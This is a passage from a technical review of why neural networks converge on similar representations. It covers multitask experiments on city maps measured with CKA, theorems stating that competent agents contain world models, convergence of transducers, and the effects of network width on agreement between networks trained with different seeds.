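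The CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance networks were the least like the others. If similarity depended only on how tightly a task constrains the map, the distance networks should have been among the most similar to the rest. The table's last column follows from plane geometry, and none of the changes it lists for distance affects CKA. Exact distances therefore determine everything about the map that CKA can detect, while triangle areas still allow it to be stretched.

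### Networks with no task in common

Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared only those with no task in common. If one network learns distances and angles and another learns distances and compass directions, a high similarity score might reflect only the distance task they share. Such overlap becomes more common as the number of tasks per network grows. Two networks that learn different pairs of the seven tasks share a task in half of all cases, and two that learn different sets of three share at least one in 88%. Average similarity across all networks could therefore rise with the number of tasks even if breadth had no effect of its own.

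In layers 4 to 6, the average CKA between networks with no common task rose to about 0.85 when each network was trained on two tasks and stayed there with three. In layer 3, it was still rising with three tasks. Park excluded the crossing task from the single-task average because the network trained on it had failed to learn, and including it would have exaggerated the increase.

The scores may plateau partly because a third task could not raise them much before they reached the level of networks that differ only in seed. In a comparison of seven two-task combinations at layer 5, all scores between different combinations were above 0.84, while networks trained on the same combination with different seeds scored at least 0.89.

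Most of these results rest on three seeds. Park also trained networks on all 21 possible pairs of tasks and all 35 possible triples, with a single seed each. This gave 105 comparisons between two-task networks with no task in common, and 70 between such three-task networks. These comparisons are not independent, because each two-task network appears in ten of them.

Chance explains little of the similarity. Each representation has 256 numbers and the comparison covers about 4,500 cities, so chance alone should produce a CKA of about 0.06 at most, whether the networks were trained on one task or three. The failed crossing network is an accidental control for architecture. It had the same design and read the same city names as the other networks, but its CKA with them was close to zero.

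When trained on crossing alone, the network stayed near chance accuracy, and the coordinates could never be recovered from its activations. When trained on crossing together with any one of the other tasks, it learned both tasks. Park suggests that the companion task gives the network a map it can use for crossing. The multitask scaling hypothesis does not cover this effect, because it concerns which solutions exist. Any network that solves both tasks also solves crossing, so the companion task must have made an existing solution to crossing easier for training to find.

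### What else changed with the number of tasks

Every run processed 42 million lines of data in batches of 128, so the number of training steps was the same for one task as for three. The amount of distinct data grew with the number of tasks, because Park generated one million lines per task. A single-task network trained on each of its one million lines 42 times, a two-task network trained on each of its two million lines 21 times, and a three-task network trained on each of its three million lines 14 times.

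Park concludes that task diversity, and not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence. This design does not fully separate the two, because it lacks a control network trained on two or three million distinct lines from a single task. More lines of the same kind would probably add little information about the map, since each city already appears about 390 times on average in a million distance questions. They could still change what the network learns, because it would see each line fewer times and have less opportunity to memorise individual answers.

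Unfinished training is a less likely explanation for the low similarity of single-task networks. Apart from the crossing network, they reached high accuracy, and their representations settled within roughly the first 15% of training.

*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), which describes the same city experiments, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world. Training on several tasks enlarges this map until it dominates the directions of greatest variation. For the network trained on all seven tasks, plotting those directions is enough to produce a recognisable world map.

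Enlarging a common part can raise CKA without removing any differences. Suppose that two networks each use two directions for the map and two more for features unrelated to anything in the other network. If the variance along each map direction is $r$ times that along each private direction, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{r^2}{r^2+1} .$$

With equal variances, CKA is 0.5. If both networks stretch the map by 55%, $r$ becomes 2.4 and CKA rises to 0.85, even though the networks keep all their private features. The kernels do become more similar, so Park's result supports the multitask hypothesis as a prediction about similarity. It is weaker evidence for the proposed reason, that few representations can perform many tasks.

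The experiment also uses only one architecture, so it cannot show whether broad training leads different architectures to similar representations. Its seven tasks all depend on the same two coordinates. A perimeter is a sum of distances, and the three sides of a triangle determine its angles and area, so networks with no task in common may still need the same information.

### What the tasks must have in common

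Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already tested tasks that lack such a common basis. They generated inputs from five hidden variables, then scrambled the inputs so that their arrangement no longer followed the variables. They trained networks on several yes/no tasks at once. In each task, the network classified an input by which side of a randomly placed boundary it lay on in the space of the five variables.

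Johnston and Fusi called a representation abstract if a simple rule learned in one part of the space of variables also worked in another. They tested this by fitting a linear regression for one variable on half of the space and testing it on the other half. They trained ten networks for each number of tasks. In networks trained on a single task, the representation collapsed onto one direction, which gave the answer to that task. Abstract representations emerged as the number of tasks passed the number of variables, and with nine tasks the regression explained more than 80% of the variance in the other half.

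They then replaced the boundary tasks with grid tasks, which divide the space into cells and randomly assign each cell "yes" or "no", so the answers are unrelated to the layout of the space. Networks trained on 15 grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation. When networks also learned 15 boundary tasks, the representation stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to produce an abstract representation. If Park's tasks had depended on unrelated facts about each city, networks trained on different tasks might not have converged.

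*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* extends this finding to recurrent networks and transformers, and its theorem shows how different tasks can lead to the same representation. The network receives noisy readings of hidden variables $x$, and task $i$ asks whether $x$ lies beyond the boundary $c_i \cdot x = b_i$, where $c_i$ has length one. An ideal network outputs the probability $p_i$ that it does. If $\mu$ is the average of $t$ readings with noise $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

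$$c_i \cdot \mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_i) .$$

A probability near one half means that $\mu$ is close to the boundary, and a probability near 0 or 1 means that it is far away. Each task therefore gives one linear equation about $\mu$, and all the variables can be solved for with as many independent tasks as there are variables. Without noise, every answer would be yes or no, with no information about distance. A recurrent network formed a continuous two-dimensional map when trained with noise, but not when trained without it.

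Two ideal networks trained on different sets of boundaries must therefore both contain $\mu$, provided each set has enough independent boundaries. Their geometry can still differ, but adding tasks reduces the difference. In a simplified case, a layer consists only of the distances to $N$ randomly oriented boundaries in a space of two variables, with inputs spread evenly in all directions. The average CKA between two such layers with different boundaries is 0.50 for one task each, 0.70 for two, 0.77 for three and 0.91 for ten. Each network stretches the space in the directions its own tasks emphasise, and these distortions average out over many tasks. Going from one task to two brings the largest gain, as it did in Park's experiment.

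The geometry also depends on the inputs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived an exact result for a simple linear network whose inputs vary in shape and colour. Their measure of abstraction, $\alpha$, compares the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects with the direction that separates them among blue ones. It equals 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. After long training,

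$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

Here $\nu_y$ is the strength of the distinction "red or round, but not both" relative to the strength of shape in the answers that the network learns to give, and $\nu_x$ is the same ratio for the inputs. If the tasks are only to report shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is 0 and abstraction is perfect. Adding "red or round, but not both" as a third task of equal weight raises $\nu_y$ to 1. If $\nu_x$ is also 1, so that both distinctions are equally strong in the inputs, $\alpha$ falls to 0.

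Adding this task to colour and shape ruled out no groupings in the earlier example of eight objects, but it completely changes the geometry in this model. Counting the representations that can perform a set of tasks therefore doesn't capture the tasks' full effect.

Yang and colleagues also report an earlier proof that the best possible solution gives a network perfect abstraction in its last layer, but trained networks often fall short of this. In a deep convolutional network trained on pictures of simple objects, abstraction levelled off well below 1.

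These studies compare a network's representation with the variables behind its inputs, whereas Park compared networks with one another. They support the explanation that tasks with a common basis can produce a common geometry, but they do not replicate Park's comparison of networks that share no task.

### A hundred invented cities

The seven-task network's clear world map suggests that it might use the same map for every task. Park tested this by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. If the network did use one map, learning the Atlantis cities' locations from one task should have enabled it to do the other tasks with those cities too.

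Park fine-tuned the network, training it further on 100,000 lines of one task involving Atlantis, mixed with 20,000 lines of the original data and a few hundred lines of each task without Atlantis. On Park's scale, 0 means no improvement on questions about Atlantis, and 1 means that the network answers them as well as it answers questions about ordinary cities.

Learning Atlantis through angles substantially improved the answers on all tasks, but learning it through distances helped only with distances. Tasks that had produced similar representations in the separate single-task networks tended to transfer better to each other, although the relationship was noisy. This is odd, because the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together. Park calls a task "divergent" if its single-task networks have low CKA with those trained on other tasks, and distance is the only example in the study.

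Park next fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. Park expected performance on each kind of question to match the better of the two single-task fine-tuning results. Pairs that included distance repeatedly fell below that level. The distance data were correct and consistent with everything else, but including them made the network worse at using what it had learned about Atlantis through the other task.

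The representations showed the same failure. Park fitted a linear regression for location on the ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when fine-tuning included distance than when it did not. A network trained with Atlantis from the start located it as accurately as any other city, so its position in the ocean did not cause the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters still transferred less well when fine-tuning included distance, which suggests a lack of capacity was not the cause either.

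Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on the distance task stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. The evidence is correlational, and because only one task is divergent, it cannot show whether low single-task similarity or some other feature of the distance task is responsible.

The result still limits what one can infer from a high similarity score. CKA measured on ordinary cities shows how a network arranges what it has already learned, but not where further training will put new information. As the enlarged map showed, two networks can reach a CKA of 0.85 and still have private directions, where new information may end up. Networks with very similar maps could therefore differ in how well they learn the same new fact.

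## Theorems on general agents: when broad competence requires a world model

All of Park's single-task networks contained the map, except the one that failed to learn. The experiment cannot show whether a network could have answered the questions equally well without it. Several recent theorems address this question for agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. The theorems concern world models, meaning internal structure from which one can predict how an environment behaves.

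The claim that an observer can extract a world model from an agent's behaviour differs from the claim that the model is present in the agent's activations. Neither claim implies that two agents encode the model similarly, which is what matters for representational similarity.

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, given its observations and goal. The theorem treats the policy as the model, even though the policy may assign the same action to every state. If leaving a valve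 open always keeps a tank at the right level, "leave it open" counts as a model of the tank. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

The newer theorems avoid the problem of the constant policy by requiring competence at many goals, which call for different actions in the same situation.

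### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities with bounded error.

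The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals require several such sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. An agent is competent up to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of that depth or less,

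$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ achieves } \psi) .$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible policy. This condition allows any architecture or training method, and the agent does not have to plan.

To estimate one transition probability, an observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent can take action $a$ first and then succeed at most $k$ times in $N$ attempts at the transition, or take a different action $b$ first and then succeed more than $k$ times in $N$ attempts. The first action commits the agent to one alternative, so it shows which one the agent treats as more likely to succeed. The observer repeats the test with larger values of $k$ until the agent switches to "at most $k$". If it switches at $k^{*}$, the estimated probability is $k^{*}/N$.

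Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and $N = 10$. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best choice | Choices open to an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 | At most 4 |

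An optimal agent switches at 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best policy could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so its behaviour still determines the probability to within 0.1.

The general theorem guarantees that

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

A goal with $N$ attempts has depth $2N+1$, so the example has $n = 21$ and the bound is 0.20, twice the largest error that can occur in this case. With 1,000 attempts, the bound falls to 0.02. Even a poor agent must therefore reveal accurate probabilities if it is competent at deep enough goals. The relative error can still be large for rare transitions. If the true probability is 0.01, an optimal agent asked about ten attempts prefers "at most 0", so the estimate is 0.

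The result is different for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve at the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every immediate goal gives no bound on any transition probability. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are, so one cannot infer them from the agent's choices. The objection to the good regulator theorem therefore still holds for these agents.

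Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. At goal depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, using deeper goals reduced the error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, after which it stopped falling.

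However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the data. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from behaviour. The experiment does not test whether agents built without a model develop one.

### From behaviour to activations

In the theorem, "contain" means that the policy determines the world model. A lookup table listing a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the assumptions, and the procedure would recover the transition probabilities from it. The observer would obtain the value 0.3 by comparing the entries for different values of $k$, even though no single entry would hold it.

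Li and colleagues use a similar example to argue for defining world models by what happens inside a network. A program could predict the board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up sequences of moves, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. On their definition, a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can extract the same description from the raw input. This definition requires the network to represent the world's current state but not how actions change it, whereas Richens and colleagues require a prediction of what each action will do.

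Richens and colleagues note that the activations must encode the world model because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations produced across all the goals together, but the activations for any one goal need only determine the next action. The rest of the information can stay in the weights, and the theorem does not imply that a linear probe could easily find it.

Extracting a model from an agent's behaviour can also miss knowledge the agent has. If an agent represents its environment accurately but plans badly, its choices would reveal little of that knowledge, while a probe of its activations might recover it. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning.

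The theorem does imply that agents converge in one sense. If two agents in the same environment satisfy the same bound, the models extracted from them can differ by at most twice that bound. This agrees with the multitask scaling hypothesis, in that competence at deeper goals leaves a narrower range of possible models. But the extracted models only summarise the agents' behaviour, and the cube and the box showed that such summaries can be identical while the representations differ.

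### What an agent's memory must distinguish

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves more about the agent's internal state. The agent may randomize its actions, and it only has to do well on average over a family of tasks, not on every goal. Most importantly, the results cover environments that the agent observes only partially, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open.

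The tasks are bets. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a possible outcome, and the agent bets for or against that outcome. Let $p$ be the outcome's probability given the agent's history so far, $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ its distance from a coin flip, and $w$ the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. The regret, which is the shortfall in success as a share of the best possible success rate, is

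$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m} .$$

Always betting the wrong way gives a regret of 0.89 if $p = 0.9$, but only 0.04 if $p = 0.51$. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, but it can often be wrong when the outcome is nearly a coin flip.

The theorem on memory follows from this. Suppose a robot has passed either a red or a green sign and now stands at a junction that looks the same in both cases. Turning left leads to the exit with probability 0.9 after a red sign and 0.1 after a green one. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way after both, and whatever it bets, its average regret on this test is at least 0.44. In general, let $q$ be the share of the evaluation in which memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, with both probabilities at least $\gamma$ away from one half. Then

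$$\text{average regret} \ge q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma} .$$

If cases like the junction made up a tenth of the evaluation, any robot with an average regret below 0.044 would have to retain some information about the sign.

This gives a stronger reason to expect a difference in activations than the theorem about fully visible environments does. The junction looks the same in both cases, so the agent's memory must differ, and a recurrent network carries its memory forward as activations. The difference need not take a simple form, since an agent that kept a complete recording of its past would also satisfy the theorem.

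Simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets cannot in general identify the probability itself, since the best bet is the same whether an outcome has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate an outcome's probability $p$, an observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance over $K$ evenly spaced levels. The share of levels at which the agent bets on the outcome estimates $p$ with a mean squared error of at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over these choices. With ten levels, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

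A corollary gives conditions under which two agents converge on equivalent memories. Histories are grouped by the confident bets they call for across all the tests, and any two groups must call for opposite confident bets on at least one test. If both agents' average regret on these tests tends to zero, and neither agent's memory distinguishes between histories in the same group, then each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other. Either memory can therefore be translated into the other without loss.

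As in the earlier example of eight objects, requiring competence can still leave several solutions possible. Nayebi's memory theorem rules out memories that merge too much, while the assumption that both agents are minimal selects among the rest. The theorem does not explain why training would produce minimal agents, but a simplicity bias might, if networks have one and it favours fewer distinctions.

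Two agents' memory states can also have very different geometry when a reversible translation links them. Suppose four memory states lie at the corners of a square, in the order A, B, C, D for one agent and A, C, B, D for the other. Each agent's state determines the other's, yet the CKA between them is 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with two neighbours is also 0.5, below the chance level of 0.67. The corollary therefore guarantees that the two agents keep the same information, but not that they would score highly on the usual similarity measures.

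### Different machines with the same behaviour

If two agents have learned the same environment, their world models should make the same predictions but could still differ in internal structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies when such models share a common minimal form. A transducer is a system with hidden states that takes actions as inputs and produces outputs, with fixed probabilities for each output and next state.

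One example is a machine with two states and two actions, "continue" and "stay". It outputs 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. "Continue" moves it to the other state and "stay" does not, so continuing at every step from the first state produces 010101 and so on. A four-state machine with two copies of each state can behave in exactly the same way. Merging the copies turns it into the two-state machine without changing any prediction. Cifuentes calls such a map a reduction. For every action, a reduction must preserve the joint probability of each output and the merged state that follows.

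Transducers with the same behaviour do not always reduce to one smallest machine that would be their common core. Cifuentes gives a counterexample in which a machine first outputs a start symbol and then, whatever the actions, outputs either 0 forever or 1 forever with equal probability. One transducer with this behaviour flips a single coin at the start and displays the result. Another flips two coins, and the next action determines which of them it displays from then on.

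No observer could tell these machines apart. But the second machine has a hidden state in which the first coin shows 0 and the second coin shows 1, so its next output depends on the action. The first machine has no such state, and mapping this state to any state of the first machine gives completely wrong predictions for at least one action. Cifuentes proves that no other machine with this behaviour can serve as a common minimal form, even if the reductions are allowed any error below the maximum.

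The two machines also differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. The output would have been the same with one coin but might have changed with two. Nayebi proves more generally that even exact knowledge of the transition probabilities is not enough to answer such questions, so competent behaviour does not determine this part of a world model.

Predictive transducers, whose hidden states contain no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs provides, do have a common minimal form. Neither coin machine is predictive, because each fixes the result before displaying it. In the minimal predictive machine, two histories lead to the same state if they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. The coin behaviour then needs four states: before the start symbol, waiting for the first digit, 0 forever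 and 1 forever. The original two-state machine is already a minimal predictive machine, since the history determines its state and its two states give different predictions.

Linear transducers also have a common minimal form. Their states are vectors, and each combination of action and output has a matrix that updates the vector. In the two-state machine, the states can be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix for "continue" with output 0 is

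$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which moves the first state to the second. It sends the second state to zero, because output 0 is impossible there. Adding up the entries of the vector gives the probability of the outputs so far.

A linear transducer removes the difference between the coin machines because it tracks a weighted mixture of hidden states. After the start symbol, the two-coin machine is always in an equal mixture of its four possible pairs, never in one of the individual pairs that caused the problem, and this mixture gives the same predictions under either action. Minimal linear transducers with the same behaviour are identical up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, so a linear stitching layer could translate between them, although their CKA could still be low.

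### When behaviour differs slightly

Two trained agents will rarely make exactly the same predictions, so a convergence result that required identical behaviour would have little practical use. Cifuentes proves that for linear transducers the common form still holds approximately when behaviours differ slightly, provided that finitely many dimensions are enough to describe the behaviour. If two behaviours differ by a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, the minimal transducer for one maps onto that for the other with an error of at most $2\Gamma\varepsilon$, where $\Gamma$ depends on the behaviour. For the two-state machine, $\Gamma$ can be 3, so a 1% difference from another machine's behaviour gives a mapping error of at most 6%.

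The condition is strict because the distance between machines is measured over sequences of any length. A machine that starts in the wrong state 1% of the time differs from the original by 1%, but one that outputs the wrong digit at 1% of steps counts as completely different, because it will almost certainly make a mistake eventually. The guarantee therefore does not cover the small, repeated errors one would expect from a learned model. Cifuentes notes that similar results hold under other choices of distance.

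Predictive transducers are more fragile. Suppose the two-state machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at the first step and outputting 1 forever. Its overall behaviour would barely change, but its minimal predictive form would gain a "broken" state unlike either of the original two. In the linear form, the vector for a history includes that history's probability, so the broken state's vector is close to zero and causes little error.

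Cifuentes restores stability for predictive transducers with a stricter measure, which compares predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. If the largest difference is less than half the smallest gap between any two states' predictions, the states of one minimal machine map onto those of the other with an error no greater than the largest difference. However, the two behaviours must allow exactly the same histories. The two-state machine has only one possible output sequence for each action sequence, so no other behaviour meets this condition. The theorem is more useful for noisy environments, such as a three-state random process in which two agents disagree only slightly about the starting state.

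Applying these results to neural networks also requires assuming that the networks contain transducers of the right kind. Cifuentes cites experiments that found structure resembling predictive transducers in transformers, but knows of none that found linear ones. One proposed test is to train networks on data from a known linear transducer and look for that transducer in their activations. If networks trained on similar data contain it, a linear map should translate between their representations.

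## Network width and convergence to the same function

The theorems on agents concern what an agent of any size needs in order to be competent. Under the capacity hypothesis, size itself is a cause of convergence. Larger networks might be more similar to each other for two quite different reasons, which predict different experimental results.

### Coverage and averaging

Huh and colleagues argue that a larger class of functions is more likely to contain the common optimum. They expect this to make networks with different architectures converge, and even networks with different training objectives if those objectives have similar optima.

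The coverage account explains less about networks that differ only in seed. Two such networks have the same function class, whatever their width, so the same best approximation is available to both. If that approximation were unique and training always found it, narrow networks would agree as closely as wide ones. Coverage therefore predicts an effect of width on agreement across seeds only if wider networks also come closer to their best available approximation.

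The averaging account relies on random differences between neurons cancelling out. In a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, the output can be an average of the neurons' contributions:

$$f(x) = \frac{g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_h(x)}{h} .$$

Neuron $i$ computes its contribution $g_i(x)$ by taking a weighted sum of the inputs, adding a constant, applying a fixed nonlinear function and multiplying the result by an output weight. The initial weights are independent random draws, so by the law of large numbers the average contribution approaches the same value for every seed as $h$ grows. Each neuron's training update depends on its own weights and on the network's output, so wide networks that start with nearly the same output and nearly the same mix of neurons change in nearly the same way. After the same amount of training, they still compute nearly the same function, even if they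 are not near an optimum.

Averaging can make representations similar without any training. Suppose the inputs spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and each of a layer's $h$ neurons responds in proportion to the input's position along one random direction. The CKA between two such layers with different random directions is about

$$\frac{h}{h+d-1}.$$

With ten dimensions, this gives 0.53 for ten neurons, 0.92 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. Neither of the wide layers has learned anything, but they really are similar, because both preserve nearly all the distances between inputs.

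| Comparison | Coverage | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seeds | Wider networks agree more only if they also train more reliably | Wider networks agree more |
| Different architectures | Networks agree more as both grow | Each architecture approaches its own limit, and the limits may differ |
| Early in training | No reason for agreement | Wide networks already agree |
| Average output of several narrow networks | No reason to match a wide network | Close to the output of a wide network |

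### Infinite width with and without feature learning

Theorists study wide networks by letting $h$ go to infinity, but the result depends on the parametrisation, including how the output is scaled. The formula above divides the sum by $h$, which is the mean-field scaling. Another common choice, the neural tangent scaling, divides it by $\sqrt h$.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1, and each neuron's contribution changes by $\delta$ in that direction. The changes add up to $h\delta$ before scaling. Under the mean-field scaling, $\delta$ must be 1 at any width, so the neurons have to change substantially. Under the neural tangent scaling, $\delta$ is only $1/\sqrt h$, or 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons. As the width grows, each neuron changes less and the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to feature learning.

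In the lazy limit, the neural tangent kernel governs training:

$$\Theta(x_1,x_2) = \nabla_w f(x_1)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_2).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a change in the weights $w$ that alters the output for one input also alters the output for another. At infinite width, this kernel is the same for every seed and does not change during training, so networks with different seeds learn in the same way. Lazy networks can therefore have similar hidden representations simply because their untrained representations were similar. This would be a poor explanation for shared learned representations, so the mean-field limit and its extensions to deep networks are more relevant.

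Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) found in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features.

### Wider networks and their representations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with layers from a quarter to seven times the standard width. They compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two representations that correlate best, and gave more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. Wider networks had more similar representations across seeds. They were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy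 and representational distance.

Morcos and colleagues suggested explanations of both kinds. One, similar to the coverage account, draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights. Large networks would then be more likely to contain the same subnetwork. The other, as in the averaging account, is that very wide networks with random weights approach a common limit.

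They compared 128 randomly chosen filters (the units of a convolutional layer) from the final layer at every width, so similarity could not rise merely because wider layers have more filters. But filters in a wide network also receive input from wide earlier layers, and averaging across those layers could make the filters more alike even before training.

Two of their other experiments show that a large function class does not guarantee convergence. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were less alike in their later layers than networks of the same design trained on the true labels, although both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly. In the other experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates reached similar training losses, yet fell into five clusters that largely corresponded to learning rate. The averaging account is consistent with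 these clusters, because it predicts agreement only among networks that train in the same way.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds at each of several widths. They found that the CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as width increased, levelling off first in the early layers. Networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network.

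Averaging alone predicts the opposite, that a narrow network will be more similar to a very wide network than to another narrow one. A very wide network has almost no random deviation from the limit, so comparing it with a narrow network involves only the narrow network's deviation, whereas comparing two narrow networks involves two. In the example with random directions, a layer of ten neurons has a CKA of 0.73 with an infinitely wide layer but only 0.53 with another layer of ten. Chance similarity therefore cannot explain the result, and narrow networks must share some systematic difference from wide ones.

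Extra information in wide networks may be part of that difference. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy, but only the wide network separated different ways of writing the same digit, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

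Gilboa and Gur-Ari then trained networks to sort photographs into three broad classes, and networks of every width did about equally well. When they retrained only the last layer to recognise narrower classes, the wider networks did better. The wide networks had kept information that the original task did not require. This resembles the example of eight objects, in which a higher cap on the number of groups allowed finer groupings than the tasks needed.

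### Wider networks and their outputs

If the averaging account is right, quadrupling the width should halve the typical difference between the outputs of two networks with different seeds, because random variation in an average of $h$ independent terms falls as $1/\sqrt h$.

Geiger and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks that sorted pictures of clothing into two groups. They multiplied each network's output by a factor $\alpha$ and subtracted its initial output, which would otherwise have added a random difference between seeds:

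$$F(x) = \alpha\,[f(w,x) - f(w_0,x)] .$$

Here $w_0$ are the initial weights and $w$ the trained ones. Large values of $\alpha$ produce lazy training and small ones produce feature learning. The variance of the output across 20 seeds fell as $1/h$ with both kinds of training, as the averaging account predicts.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. Once the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, making them larger still reduced their test error. However, the averaged output of 20 networks had nearly the same error at every size beyond that point. Most of the benefit of extra size in this experiment therefore came from reducing random variation between networks, rather than from being able to represent better functions.

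The width needed to suppress this variation depends on the amount of data. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) studied networks that learned simple polynomials. With enough data, every finite network did worse than the infinite-width limit, mainly because of variation between initialisations. This shortfall began at a dataset size that grew roughly as the square root of width, so avoiding it with twice the data required about four times the width. Stronger feature learning delayed the shortfall to larger datasets.

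In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to larger networks and harder tasks. They used the maximal update parametrisation, which preserves feature learning in very wide networks of many designs, including transformers. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, residual networks of width 128 behaved almost like the widest ones throughout one pass through the data. Similar behaviour required a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for one pass through a language task based on Wikipedia text.

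The networks' outputs also agreed on individual test inputs. This is stronger evidence than equal accuracy, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Internally, the CKA between each network's kernel and that of the widest network rose towards 1. In transformers, the attention matrices, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, became nearly identical. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency with the neural tangent parametrisation.

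Sufficiently wide networks computed similar functions from early in training, long before they could have reached an optimum. The averaging account explains this, but the coverage account does not.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks gradually fell behind as training continued, while wider networks matched the widest for longer. Vyas and colleagues divided this gap into variance and bias. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds removes the variance. The bias is the remaining gap between that average and an infinitely wide network, which they approximated with the widest network they trained.

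Narrow networks had much more bias than variance, and their bias was larger on harder tasks. A single wide network outperformed many narrow ones averaged together, unlike in the experiment with odd and even digits, so random differences between seeds are not the only reason width matters. The result is compatible with the coverage account, since a narrow network may be unable to compute a sufficiently good function. But Vyas and colleagues compared networks after the same number of training steps, so the narrow ones might also have been learning more slowly. Training them until they stopped improving would help separate these explanations.

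The agreement weakened further when networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images. Their performance on those images still differed with width, even among the widest networks, although the differences on test images shrank towards zero. Wider networks usually perform better, but overfitting could reverse this advantage.

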